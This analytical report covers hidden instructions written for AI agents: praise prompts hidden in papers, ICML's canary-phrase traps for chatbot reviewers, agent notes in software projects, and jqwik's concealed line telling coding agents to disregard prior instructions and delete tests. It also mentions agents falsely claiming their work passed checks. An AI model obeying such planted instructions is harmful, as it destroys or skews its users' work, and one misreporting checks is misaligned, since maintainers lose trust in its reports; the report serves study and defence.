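People write instructions for other people's agents when those agents turn up in work they care about, such as the review of a scientific paper, a software project or a class assignment. Some want the agent to do something for them. Others want to find out whether an agent is there, tell it the rules or drive it away. These instructions can work because a language model may treat any text it reads as a command.

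### Authors who asked for praise

Some researchers who review papers for journals and conferences paste them into a chatbot and submit what it writes, and some authors have tried to take advantage of this. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that 17 preprints (papers posted online before review) contained hidden lines asking AI reviewers for praise. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. One co-author, a professor at Waseda University in Tokyo, defended the line as a counter to lazy reviewers who use AI. But a request for praise rewards the author when a reviewer is lazy, without exposing the reviewer.

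*Hey, Neurips and ICML*, a post on a statistics blog, traces the trick of hiding lines in papers to a November 2024 social media post by Jonathan Lorraine and a paper by Rui Ye and colleagues that December. Both were meant to expose the weakness. In a simulation, Ye and colleagues found that manipulating 5% of reviews could push 12% of papers out of the top 30%. Honest authors therefore lose places to papers with hidden lines.

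Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that Nick Brown, who investigates suspicious papers, searched a preprint for the word "ignore" and found a tiny text box in the same colour as the graph behind it. The authors had used it to request a "balanced but ultimately good review," which an editor would find less suspicious than pure praise. They confirmed inserting the line, and the publisher, Taylor & Francis, retracted the journal version, according to Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026).

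The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) forbids authors to do this. Under its *Peer-review Ethics*, ICML can reject every paper by an author whose submission contains such a line, even if some co-authors didn't know about it.

### How ICML caught reviewers using chatbots

ICML then hid its own instructions in every paper submitted to its 2026 conference. Its organizers wanted to catch reviewers who used language models after agreeing not to.

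ICML had two policies for reviewers. Policy A banned any use of language models in reviewing. Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper or polish their writing, but not to judge the paper. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that everyone under the ban had either chosen it or agreed to accept either policy. Some had a strong reason to agree, since ICML required authors who wanted their own papers reviewed under the ban to be willing to follow it themselves.

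The organizers adapted a method by Rao, Kumar, Lakkaraju and Shah. They compiled a list of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They then added an instruction in the paper's PDF to include both phrases in the review. An ordinary reader couldn't see the instruction, but if a reviewer gave the PDF to a chatbot and copied its answer, the phrases would usually end up in the review, where the organizers could search for them.

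A false match is very unlikely. The list allows about 14 billion pairs, so the chance of drawing any given pair is less than 1 in 10 billion. If an honest review happened to contain ten of the phrases, it would contain 45 pairs, and the chance that the organizers had drawn one of them for that paper would be about 1 in 320 million. If all of the roughly 80,000 reviews ICML received were like this, the chance of even one false match would be about 1 in 4,000. The organizers put that chance at 1 in 10,000 for all the reviews under the ban.

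The organizers chose the phrases at random, so the method doesn't depend on any theory about how people or machines write. ICML didn't use general AI-text detectors, which do depend on one.

However, the error rate covers only coincidental matches. A reviewer who spotted the instruction and quoted it in a complaint would also produce a match, so a person checked every flagged review. A confirmed match shows that the reviewer used a model at some point, but not that the review was bad, and Agarwal and colleagues make no claim about the quality of the reviews.

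They found 795 violations, about 1% of all reviews, by 506 reviewers. Of those reviewers, 398 were "reciprocal reviewers," who review in return for having their own work considered. ICML rejected the 497 papers linked to them, about 2% of all submissions. It also deleted the flagged reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used a model for more than half of their reviews. The penalties also affected people who had broken no rule, such as co-authors of the rejected papers. Some authors whose papers lost reviews had to wait for new ones.

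### How many did the trap miss?

In tests before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time when nobody interfered. But reviewers could remove the instruction or rewrite the chatbot's answer, and the method was public knowledge for almost the entire review period. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that it may have caught only the most careless reviewers.

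A survey in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) supports this. Of the responding reviewers under the ban, 22.5% admitted using a language model anyway. If that share were typical, the 506 reviewers caught would be all the violators only if the ban covered about 2,250 people, and ICML had more than 17,000 reviewers. The comparison is rough, because only 1,486 people answered the survey, and asking a chatbot to explain a term would break the ban without leaving a phrase in the review.

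The conference also randomly assigned some reviewers and papers to the two policies. The policy made almost no difference to scores, final decisions or reviewers' confidence, though reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer. This weakens the argument that a ban leads to better decisions but doesn't refute it, because many people broke the rules under both policies, which would shrink any difference between the groups. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% of responding reviewers admitted at least one forbidden use.

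ICML's case for punishing people is based more on the fact that they broke a promise. Some authors also didn't want their unpublished work given to a language model, regardless of how that affected the work's score.

### Objections at NeurIPS

NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, also used hidden instructions in 2026. It bans reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots because this breaches confidentiality, but lets them use chatbots for background research. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that several reviewers objected.

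One reviewer, Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, sometimes converts papers to Word files, which made some of the hidden instructions visible. He assumed the first paper's authors had planted the line and initially rejected the paper. He withdrew the rejection after finding hidden lines in a second paper and reading a discussion on Reddit. He warned that other papers may have been rejected because of the same mistake. The organizers told reviewers who contacted them not to penalize the papers, but reviewers who saw the line and didn't report it wouldn't get that guidance.

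Auer also argued that a trap "that presumes bad faith" damages the trust that peer review depends on. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, called hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that blames reviewers too much and doesn't address the larger problems of peer review.

Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML and shared the method with NeurIPS, replied that it is "viable and feasible." He said it had identified hundreds of violators and that researchers had given it "overwhelming support" because they were tired of pasted AI reviews. This is a good answer to doubts about whether the method works, but it doesn't address Auer's mistaken rejection. Approval at ICML also may not carry over to NeurIPS, because ICML's reviewers could choose between policies.

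ICML's error rate may not apply to NeurIPS either. ICML's calculation requires phrases to be drawn anew for each paper, but Atito found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed. If the phrases were also the same, NeurIPS couldn't rely on that calculation. An honest reviewer might also easily write one of the telltale phrases, "The claims of the paper."

### Open instructions in software projects

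Many software projects publish their code and let strangers propose changes, called pull requests, which the project's maintainers accept or reject. Coding agents can now produce pull requests faster than maintainers can read them.

Some maintainers respond by openly telling agents how to behave, often in AGENTS.md, a public text file of instructions for coding agents that sits beside the code. GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* describes how AutoGPT, an open-source agent project, uses such files. Its maintainers first improved their ordinary documentation, which made no difference because agents didn't look for it. They then wrote instructions in files named for Anthropic's Claude, but agents from other companies ignored those. AGENTS.md worked better, although too many of these files distracted the agents.

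AutoGPT's maintainers warn that they automatically close any pull request that doesn't follow their template. They built software to do this but never needed it, because agents followed the template after reading the warning. Nicholas Tindle, one of the maintainers, treats departures from the template as a sign that the contributor is human, and he is more lenient with those contributors. The template also requires a test plan, and its wording prompts agents to load further instructions for starting the program and testing the change. Tindle's team now rarely receives code that doesn't work, though it still gets working code that the project doesn't want. This is one team's account, and it includes no earlier count for comparison.

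The maintainers also use measures that don't depend on agents following instructions. The project's software blocks a change until automated tests cover enough of the code. Contributors must also sign a legal agreement in a web browser, which is difficult for agents, and the team closes the request if nobody signs within a week. In this report's terms, these measures are changes of fact.

Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, looked for rules on AI in 1,000 popular projects and found them in 118. Of these policies, 78% allow contributions made with AI, and 22% discourage them. Just over half require contributors to disclose that they used AI, and 74% require human involvement. Some limit disclosure to cases where the AI's part was "significant" or "substantial," so a contributor or an agent has to guess how much AI use must be disclosed.

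### A fast track that didn't exist

The maintainer of awesome-mcp-servers, a popular list of tools that AI models can connect to, wanted to know which contributors were agents. Submissions had risen from a handful a day to 20, 50 or more, and many had the same mechanical wording. Some agents falsely claimed that their work had passed its checks. The maintainer added a note to the contribution guidelines promising agents faster approval if they put three robot emojis in their pull request titles.

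In the first 24 hours, 21 of 40 new pull requests carried the emojis, according to the maintainer's post, Glama's *Open Source Has a Bot Problem*. The maintainer guessed that another 8 came from agents that hadn't followed the note, which would bring the agents' total to 29, or about 73%. But even the 21 could include a person who added the emojis to get the fast track or because they enjoyed the joke.

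There was no fast track. The maintainer used the emojis to prioritize people, so an agent that marked itself would probably wait longer. The note was both an embedded instruction and a false signal, and it disadvantaged the users who had sent the agents.

Godot, a free engine for making video games, bans contributions written entirely by AI. In April 2026, the contributor StarryWorm proposed copying awesome-mcp-servers by adding a note that asks AI agents to identify themselves. StarryWorm (2026) reported in *Add self-disclosure for AI bots* that agents had already done so in more than 400 pull requests to awesome-mcp-servers. StarryWorm put Godot's note in a comment, which is hidden on the formatted page that most people read but visible in the underlying file that agents tend to read.

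One participant objected that a promise of faster approval would mean "explicitly lying to humans," especially newcomers who didn't understand the joke. He then noticed that most people wouldn't see the comment. Another maintainer asked whether any evidence showed that a trick worked better than a plain request, and StarryWorm didn't know of a comparison. The reviewers preferred to try the honest version first and keep the trick in reserve, and the project adopted a plain request for disclosure on April 21.

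Neither version can catch an agent that never opens the guidelines or one whose user has told it to pose as a person. Participants also expected agents to learn about such notes eventually. A plain request would be less affected by this, because an agent willing to disclose that it is an agent has no reason to stop once it recognizes the note.

### jqwik tells agents to delete code

Johannes Link maintains jqwik, a library for testing Java software. He believes that generative AI is unethical, and on May 25, 2026, he released version 1.10.0, which printed a line telling coding agents to disregard their previous instructions and delete all jqwik tests and code. The line appeared every time somebody ran their tests.

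jqwik then printed control codes that erased the line from an interactive terminal. A person watching the screen saw nothing, but an agent that captured the raw output would receive the line, and so would anyone reading a saved log. *protestware for coding agents* (2026) points out that this reverses the usual way of hiding something in software. Link left the source code open to inspection and concealed the output.

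Programmers had used their own packages for protest before. In 2022, one maintainer's package overwrote files on computers that appeared to be in Russia or Belarus, while other packages only displayed anti-war messages. jqwik also just printed text, so it did harm only if an agent obeyed. Security scanners look for suspicious actions such as network connections, and would probably miss a sentence in plain English.

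Ramon Batllet, a Java developer, found the line two days after the release. Ars Technica's *Fed up with vibe coders, dev sneaks data-nuking prompt injection* reports that Anthropic's Claude Code had flagged the instruction and refused to follow it. The Executive Brief's *Jqwik’s May 25 stdout order wiped bot-made tests* claims that other developers' agents did delete tests, but Batllet said only that a weaker agent might do this, and no confirmed case has emerged.

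Batllet accepted that Link could oppose the use of AI with his library, but objected that the person harmed would be "the human operator downstream whose work the agent destroys," as TechSpot quotes him. The line also probably put users of small models on their own computers at greater risk than customers of the large AI companies, whose models are better at resisting such commands.

Batllet removed jqwik from his project, and a maintainer of a widely used database driver said he would look for another testing library. HD Moore, a veteran open-source developer, said the change "just seems mean" because Link had hidden the message and put users' own tests at risk. But OSnews sided with Link and mocked the long complaints on the project's page as AI-generated. Some commenters on Slashdot's *Fed Up With Vibe Coders, Dev Sneaks Data-Nuking Prompt Injection* called the line malware. Others thought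 no sensible program should follow it and blamed people who let an unreliable agent delete files.

The release notes for 1.10.0 had discouraged use with coding agents but had not mentioned the line. After Batllet complained, Link added a full description, then told users to stop using that version. He replaced it with 1.10.1, which no longer tells agents to delete anything. The new message forbids AI agents to use the library and tells them to ignore the library's test results, and users can switch it off with a setting. The new message is much less dangerous, but an agent that obeyed it could still miss a failed test and leave a bug in the user's program.

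### Hidden lines in homework

To catch students who use chatbots, some teachers hide an instruction in the assignment, such as to include an irrelevant word or take an unusual angle. A student who copies the whole assignment into a chatbot copies the instruction too, and the teacher then looks for the word or angle in the essay.

Will Teague, a historian at Angelo State University in Texas, described one such test in HuffPost in November 2025. His students had to write about a book on a planned slave rebellion, and he used a hidden line to ask for a Marxist perspective. The line exposed 33 of the 122 papers. When Teague gave the class a chance to confess, another 14 students admitted using AI. If all 47 had used AI, the line caught about 70% of the users, or less if others stayed silent.

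This evidence is weaker than ICML's. A student might choose a Marxist perspective unaided, so the teacher has to judge whether the essay fits what that student knows. Everyone in the class also received the same line, so one student who found it could warn the rest. Giving each student a different random phrase would help with both problems.

Other researchers have tried to make chatbots fail at the assignment instead. In 2024, Salim and colleagues at the University of Arizona altered introductory programming problems to confuse language models. In a user study, the alterations cut the average correctness of the answers by 77%, though the effect depended on how noticeable the alterations were.

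Hidden lines can also make innocent students look guilty. A blind student may use a screen reader, which reads a document's text aloud, including white letters on a white page. The student may take the hidden line as part of the assignment and follow it, and the essay would then look like a chatbot's work. The same could happen to students with dyslexia who listen to their reading, or to anyone who pastes the assignment into a plain text file. A teacher can reduce this risk by adding that human readers should ignore the line, and by talking to a student before making an accusation. Conferences face the same problem if a reviewer's screen reader reads out an instruction hidden in a paper.

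### Who sees the line and who pays

| Where the line was | What it asked for | Who could easily miss it | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' papers | A good review | Editors and reviewers | Competing authors |
| ICML's review copies | Two odd phrases | Reviewers | Rule-breakers and their co-authors |
| AutoGPT's AGENTS.md files | Work that follows the rules | Nobody who opens the file | The agent's user, who pays for the extra work |
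| awesome-mcp-servers | A mark in the title | Nobody who reads the guidelines | Users misled about the fast track |
| Godot | Disclosure | Readers of the formatted page | Contributors who broke the ban |
| jqwik 1.10.0 | Deletion of tests and code | Programmers at a terminal | Those programmers |
| Homework | An odd word or angle | Sighted students | Cheaters and some honest students |

The person who could have prevented the harm is often someone who might not notice the instruction. A programmer who saw jqwik's message could have stopped the agent before it deleted anything. Auer saw a hidden line but couldn't tell who had written it. NeurIPS could have prevented his mistake by signing its instructions, but that would have revealed the trap to any reviewer who found them.

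Link also had less control over the setting than the others. ICML ran the review process, and Godot's maintainers decide what goes into Godot. Link owned the library, but his message appeared on other people's computers and told agents to delete files there.

Hidden instructions may stop working as models get better at resisting them. Most models followed ICML's instruction in early 2026, while Claude Code refused jqwik's in May. The difference may lie in the requests, since adding a phrase to a review looks like an ordinary formatting rule and deleting somebody's work does not. But a model that reported every hidden instruction to its user would thwart both authors who want praise and conferences that want to catch cheats. AutoGPT's maintainers would lose nothing, because a contributor who wants a change accepted also wants the agent to follow the project's rules.

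## When is steering contestation, and when is it manipulation?

Contestation means challenging a system's decisions or effects, through formal channels or direct action. Manipulation means influencing a target by deceiving it or bypassing its judgement. One act can be both. A resident who reports a fake crash to Waze is challenging the app's effect on their street, but also deceiving every driver who believes the report.

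### The case for acting from outside

Kulynych and colleagues argue that the people a system harms are well placed to change its inputs. They feel the effects directly, they know more about what would help them than the provider's model captures, and they can act without the provider's cooperation. The last advantage matters most to people who don't use the system. A driver who dislikes Waze can delete it, but the residents of a street can't opt out of the traffic it sends them and have no say in how it chooses routes.

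People who feel a harm can be wrong about its cause, though. Leonia's police chief blamed apps for the borough's rush-hour traffic, but the state's counts didn't support this.

Kulynych and colleagues also think that steering can be useful even when the provider defeats it, because the countermeasure exposes the provider's priorities. That is plausible for their simulated bank, which would reveal something about its motives if it adjusted its model to keep refusing poor applicants who would repay. But when Waze discards a false crash report, it reveals only that it wants an accurate map.

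Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum defend a related tactic called obfuscation. *Vernacular Resistance to Data Collection and Analysis* describes it as producing misleading, false or ambiguous data to confuse an adversary, or to make good data more expensive to separate from bad. AdNauseam, for example, clicks on every ad its user sees, so the advertising network learns nothing from the clicks. According to *Hiding in Plain Sight*, in Issues in Science and Technology, Brunton and Nissenbaum compare such tools to the "weapons of the weak," James C. Scott's name for the small acts of defiance he studied among Malaysian peasants.

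According to a review on Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, Brunton and Nissenbaum think obfuscation is appropriate when people can't opt out, the data collector has far more power and information than they do, nobody can tell what it will do with the data, and there is neither trust nor adequate protection. In a talk summarized by Zuckerman, Nissenbaum based this on the principle that people are tyrannized to the extent that others can control them by arbitrary decisions.

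A resident who sends Waze false data about a shortcut past her home could claim to meet most of these conditions. But unlike AdNauseam's user, who sends false data about herself to a company that is watching her, the resident misleads strangers who rely on the data about a public road.

### Spoiled information and displaced harm

Crash reports are useful because most of them are true. Suppose drivers in a city send 100 reports a day and 95 are accurate. If residents add 50 invented ones, only 95 of the 150, or 63%, are accurate. Drivers then have more reason to ignore a warning about a real pile-up. The company can demand more evidence, as Waze does for closures. That stops one person acting alone from posting a false report, but it also delays accurate reports, such as one about a fallen tree.

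Brunton and Nissenbaum consider four objections to obfuscation: dishonesty, waste, free riding and polluted data. According to Issues in Science and Technology, they concede that obfuscation is lying but argue that a legitimate purpose can justify it. Gürses and colleagues regard false inputs to an optimization system as feedback, so they deny that such inputs are dishonest. Brunton and Nissenbaum's answer is better, because someone who admits to lying still has to explain what the lie is for and who will believe it.

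Gürses and colleagues have a stronger reply about free riding, which is that users of these systems already free-ride on non-users and on existing infrastructure. This is a fair reply to a commuter who saves three minutes by driving past somebody's house, but it doesn't help a driver who reaches the hospital late after believing a false report of a road closure.

Kulynych and colleagues also concede that steering can move harm elsewhere and that the strongest groups will probably win an arms race. Gürses and colleagues add that counter-optimization can reproduce every harm of optimization, and that some people will reject or suffer from whatever definition of benefit its designers choose. They still defend counter-optimization because they don't want only a privileged few to have the tools, and because spammers and search optimizers already practise it.

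The trade in generative engine optimization (GEO) suggests that wider access won't make the contest equal. A residents' association could afford the $14 that Liu and colleagues paid for 13 posts, but a company can buy posts every day. Kulynych and colleagues also identify a technical limit. If a system tracks people continuously through many channels, changing one input does little, so a protective tool would have to simulate all of a person's behaviour.

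*Privacy's Trust Gap* objects that obfuscation can provide only second-best privacy, because the best would come from rules and design that make data processing safe. An invented crash is likewise second best to an enforced turn ban. But people who can't get the better protection may be right to use the worse one if they aren't harming others.

### Demands, resistance and gaming

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) uses "contestation" more narrowly, for explicit demands to the people responsible for a system, and "resistance" for only evading or subverting the system. By this definition, Timothy Connor's false reports to Waze were resistance, since he asked nothing of the company and the reports worked only while it didn't notice. San Francisco's cone protesters came closer to contestation, because they publicly explained their objections before a state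 vote.

Pi and colleagues studied 43 cases and found six ways institutions push back. They deny responsibility, deny or play down the harm, restrict who can challenge them, defend the system, keep its workings secret, or make small concessions and delay the rest. In Idaho, people who depended on Medicaid, the public health programme, challenged the formula that set their care budgets. The state called the formula a trade secret. The plaintiffs then argued they had been unable to contest the cuts properly, and in 2017 they won a commitment to replace the formula. After 14 years of dispute, the state still hadn't fully replaced it.

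In contrast, the British government dropped its algorithm for school exam grades in 2020, the same year that students protested. The harm was immediate, people knew what had caused it, and teachers' assessments were available as a substitute. But the harm from through traffic builds up gradually, several apps and thousands of drivers contribute to it, and the cars have to go somewhere. Pi and colleagues chose well-documented public disputes, so their cases don't show how often formal demands succeed, but they do show that a formal channel can take many years to help anyone.

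Companies often call steering "gaming the system." In *The Algorithm Game* (2018), the law professors Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky describe gaming as a series of moves in which people change the measurements an algorithm relies on, to get better treatment or sometimes to protest, and its designers respond. Bambauer and Zarsky argue that the law already encourages some of these moves and discourages others, with mixed effects on accuracy, fairness, efficiency and personal autonomy. Calling steering "gaming" therefore doesn't settle whether it is wrong.

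Malte Ziewitz found a similar ambiguity in his fieldwork with search optimization consultants in Britain (*Rethinking Gaming*, 2019). The boundary between good and bad optimization kept shifting, and consultants had to work out the unclear cases themselves, while the search engine kept the power to penalize them. Google's spam rules are useful evidence of what other publishers and users expect. But Google also has its own interests, so breaking its rules isn't automatically unethical.

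Kulynych and colleagues answer the charge of gaming by defending the tools only in matters of social justice, where the users are those least able to cope with a system's effects. Two of their own examples show that this limit doesn't separate contestation from manipulation. Instacart customers tip 22 cents in the app and the rest in cash to get delivery workers fairer pay, and doctors change the codes on insurance claims to get higher reimbursements. Both may help someone with little power, but the worker does receive the cash tip, while a false code deceives the insurer and could raise other patients' premiums.

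### What makes influence manipulative?

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence another person's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. People usually know when someone is trying to persuade or coerce them, but they can't take a hidden influence into account.

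The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* roughly groups theories of manipulation by whether they treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. One version of the first holds that manipulation bypasses reason by being hidden. But nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips all seem manipulative, and people usually notice them. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden.

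Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation need not be hidden. In one example, a father openly tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. Klenk also objects that if manipulation requires successful concealment, whether an act is manipulation depends on how alert the victim is. Claude Code spotted jqwik's hidden instruction and refused it, so on the strict hidden-influence view no manipulation took place, even though jqwik's author, Johannes Link, did the same thing to agents that might have obeyed.

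Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to do something and picks a method without caring whether it will show that person the reasons for doing it. This isn't always wrong. Parents may influence small children this way because the children can't yet follow the reasons.

If Klenk's test applies to agents, it separates the Birch hotel's moves well. Stating the true distance gives the agent a reason to choose the Birch, and a price cut creates another reason and makes it visible. The hidden line would work just as well if the Birch were a terrible hotel. The test would also count as manipulation the directions from the provider studied by Wang and colleagues, which led agents to build a personal case for its product and would have been the same whether or not the product suited the user.

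By the same test, ICML's hidden prompt is manipulative, because a chatbot has no reason of its own to put two odd phrases in a review. So anyone who accepts Klenk's definition needs a further argument to show that a particular act is wrong. Philosophers disagree so much about the terms that Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, warns that people may argue past each other.

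Every page has to present its facts in some order, but a seller is still responsible for burying the fact that would have put the buyer off. A GEO writer might argue that, because some order is unavoidable, choosing the one agents prefer can't be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges, which are subtle changes to how choices are presented, with the example of a packed train. A passenger can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't excuse deliberately bumping a rival off the train.

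### Can an agent be manipulated, or only its user?

Susser and colleagues limit their definition to persons. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* reports that most philosophers who work on the topic think a manipulator must intend to get the target to do something and must show too little concern for the target. The second condition is hard to apply to an AI agent. If a booking agent has no interests, nobody can show too little concern for it, though a seller can still show too little concern for the traveller.

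An agent might count as open to manipulation because it weighs evidence and others can bypass that process. On this view, hidden instructions and false signals are manipulative even if no person ever sees them. This fits how security researchers talk and gives developers a clear fault to fix. But it puts a trap for a crawler that ignores a site's rules in the same category as a fraud on a shopper. It also doesn't explain why manipulating an agent is wrong. Manipulation is usually considered wrong because it violates a person's autonomy, and that reason applies to an agent only if it has autonomy that deserves respect.

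If only people can be manipulated, then a driver who takes a detour around an invented crash is a victim, and so is a traveller who books a hotel because of forged reviews that only the agent read, but a crawler lost in a maze of filler pages is not. This view focuses on the people who bear the consequences, but it misses some serious wrongs. If an agent obeyed jqwik and deleted a programmer's tests, the programmer would lose work even though nobody had influenced their judgement.

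*Manipulation, injustice, and technology* approaches manipulation from the victim's side, treating manipulated behaviour as behaviour explained by an injustice. On this account, technology can manipulate people without having intentions of its own. A traveller could therefore be manipulated through an honest, well-designed agent that acted on someone else's lie.

Asking how steering affects people is a more useful way to judge third parties. A user who delegates a purchase still has a stake in how the agent chooses, so deceiving the agent wrongs the user even if the user never looks at the options. Damage such as deleted files is a separate objection, and calling it manipulation adds little.

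### Is deceiving a machine hacking or fraud?

*Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) examines whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, covers people who fool machine learning systems, and finds no clear answer. The Act is best known for banning unauthorized access, and a person who alters a road sign doesn't log in to anything. But the Act also covers someone who knowingly transmits "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damages a computer without authorization. An altered sign arguably transmits information to a car's camera.

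Earlier rulings differ on how broadly the Act applies. In *United States v. Mitra*, the court treated a radio signal that jammed an emergency dispatch system as a transmission under the Act. In *Fink v. Time Warner Cable*, the court held that the transmission didn't have to be malicious. But in *United States v. Kane*, the court refused to apply the Act to a gambler who had discovered that pressing a video poker machine's buttons in a certain order made it declare him the winner. The court's reason was that he hadn't got around any security measure. A seller who discovers wording that a shopping agent always prefers is in a similar position, though *Kane* is unpublished and carries little weight as precedent.

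Unless an attack hits certain government computers, the Act also generally requires it to cause at least $5,000 in damage, injure someone, threaten public safety, affect medical equipment or hit many computers. A single false crash report would rarely do any of these.

Boing Boing's *Danger Will Robinson* (2018) quotes the same paper's comparison between a company founder who defaces a stop sign to mislead a driverless car and a shoplifter who makes up her face to fool a grocery store's facial recognition. Defacing the sign could kill someone, while the shoplifter makes the store lose some groceries, but the two acts look much alike under the Act. Calo and colleagues worry that courts will struggle to punish dangerous tricks without also threatening people who wear makeup to avoid surveillance. They add that companies that fail to prepare for such tricks are as irresponsible as those with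 poor security.

Researchers who test these weaknesses face the same uncertainty, and the Act has no exemption for them. Kumar, Penney and colleagues attributed part of the risk to a split in how courts read the Act (*Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, 2020). SC Media, covering a talk by the same researchers, reported that the legal risk varies widely across methods such as putting tape on a stop sign and flooding a system with bad data.

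The US Supreme Court settled part of that split in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021, holding that a police officer who was allowed to use a licence-plate database didn't break the Act by searching it for an improper purpose. The Ninth Circuit's 2026 ruling on Perplexity's Comet also concerned access, and treated the user as the one visiting Amazon's site. Neither court had to decide whether a false signal from outside can "damage" a computer.

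Of the cases in earlier sections, jqwik 1.10.0 fits the damage provision best because it sent a command to delete data. A prosecutor would still have to prove that Link intended the damage and that the damage was serious enough, and no deletion has been confirmed.

Fraud law fits lies more naturally. The UK's Fraud Act 2006 expressly covers false statements submitted to a machine, even if no human handles them. However, the liar must intend to gain money or property, or to cause someone else to lose it or risk losing it. Forged hotel reviews could qualify as fraud, but inventing a crash to get a quiet evening probably wouldn't.

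### Six criteria

Neither the definitions nor the law sorts these cases reliably, so it helps to ask several narrower questions. Each question below separates two acts that otherwise look alike.

- Truthfulness: does the act make anyone believe something false? A city that reports a real closure and a resident who invents one may both empty a street, but only the resident deceives drivers.
- Openness: can the people it affects find out what is happening and who is responsible? A paid forum post that names its sponsor passes, and the same post without the name fails.
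- Standing: has the system harmed the actor, or is the actor in charge of the place? The Birch can rewrite its own page but not the Alder's.
- Proportionality: does the act do more than its purpose requires? Telling agents not to use a library is a much smaller step than telling them to delete their users' work.
- Cost: who pays? A cone on a robotaxi in an empty car park mostly costs the company, but the same cone outside a fire station could cost a life.
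- Formal channel: could the actor get a remedy by asking, voting or suing, and soon enough to matter? A town can pass a turn ban, while a person whom an advertising network tracks may have nobody to petition.

The table shows how they apply to seven cases, assuming that the GEO page is accurate and on the seller's own site, and that the crawler decoy is in an area that robots.txt forbids.

| Case | Truthful? | Open? | Standing | Proportionate? | Who pays | Formal channel | Verdict |
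|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed bump | Yes | Yes | Town is harmed and in charge | If few streets change | Residents, drivers, perhaps the next town | The town is using it | Legitimate |
| False crash report | No | No | Resident is harmed, not in charge | Small lie, repeated daily | Drivers | Yes, often slow | Illegitimate |
| Cone on a robotaxi | Partly | Yes, in public view | Weak | Depends on the place | Company, passengers, people stuck behind | Yes | Sometimes defensible |
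| GEO page | Yes | Yes | Seller is in charge | Yes | Less visible rivals | Not needed | Legitimate |
| Crawler decoy | No | No | Owner is in charge | If the content is harmless | Crawler's operator | The request in robots.txt | Legitimate |
| ICML prompt | Yes | Not while it works | Conference is in charge | Detection yes, penalties less so | Rule-breakers, their co-authors | Yes | Legitimate for detection |
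| jqwik 1.10.0 | Yes | No | In charge of the library only | No | Programmers | A plain notice or licence terms | Illegitimate |

Counting how many criteria a case passes would be a poor way to judge it, because the criteria matter to different degrees in different cases. The decoy fails on both truthfulness and openness but seems acceptable, while jqwik involved no false statement but still threatened to destroy people's work.

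### Where the criteria conflict

In the first two rows, the honest measure can waste more time than the false one. Suppose a speed bump adds 10 seconds to each of 2,000 trips a day, for a total delay of about 5.6 hours. A false crash report that sends 100 drivers on a two-minute detour delays them by about 3.3 hours in total. The speed bump is still easier to justify because drivers can see it, residents can vote out the council that built it, and the map remains accurate for everyone else.

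That defence is incomplete, because people in the next town can't vote in this one. If the bump sends traffic there, they can make the same complaint about the town that the town made about Waze. New Jersey requires state approval for local rules that affect a state road, which frustrated Leonia but gives outsiders some protection. So the verdict on the speed bump holds only if somebody considers where the traffic will go.

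The false crash report is hardest to condemn when lives are at stake. If app-guided traffic were blocking the only way out of a town during a wildfire, as Los Gatos residents described, and no official answered the phone, a lie that cleared the road might be justified. But a resident could truthfully report that the road is jammed, and drivers who knew why would have a better reason to stay away. The lie is much harder to excuse during an ordinary rush hour, and residents aren't entitled to mislead strangers even if their town council is slow to act.

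When formal channels don't work, deception can be easier to justify if it misleads only the party causing the harm. Obfuscation against a company that tracks people is therefore easier to defend than submitting false data to a public map, which also misleads the map's other users. Even AdNauseam, which automatically clicks on ads to obscure a user's interests, doesn't entirely avoid this problem, because advertisers that pay per click may pay for its false clicks.

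The cone protest was open, but the burden it put on other people is the hardest part to defend. The activists could also have put their case to the state commission that was about to vote, though official channels may be slow. Santa Monica residents waited about 18 months after Waymo's charging lots opened before a court stopped the overnight operations. A short protest in a quiet place is defensible if someone stays beside the car to remove the cone when an ambulance or bus needs to pass. Leaving a disabled car in traffic is not defensible, because the people behind it didn't choose how companies test robotaxis.

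The answer engine hasn't harmed the seller with the GEO page, but the seller doesn't need a grievance to tell the truth about their own product. People need a grievance to justify imposing burdens on others. The steering would no longer be legitimate if the page contained invented statistics, or if the seller secretly paid somebody else to post the same facts.

The crawler decoy is deceptive because it presents filler as part of the site. Its best defence is that the crawler's operator can avoid it by respecting robots.txt, and that no one else has a reason to read it. This defence is stronger for Cloudflare's maze of accurate but irrelevant pages than for a tarpit full of nonsense, which could reach the users of a model trained on it. It doesn't justify a cloaked page of false claims about a real person. It is also weaker when an agent is fetching a page for a user who has never heard of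 robots.txt.

ICML's trap would fail if reviewers knew the hidden phrases, but an organization can announce that it checks for chatbot use without revealing each check. Reviewers under the ban had agreed not to use language models, so it was reasonable to test whether they kept their word. Rejecting papers because of one author's conduct as a reviewer is harder to defend, since the other authors may have had no way to supervise that review. NeurIPS could have reduced the risk of mistakes like Sören Auer's by telling every reviewer in advance that hidden text might come from the conference.

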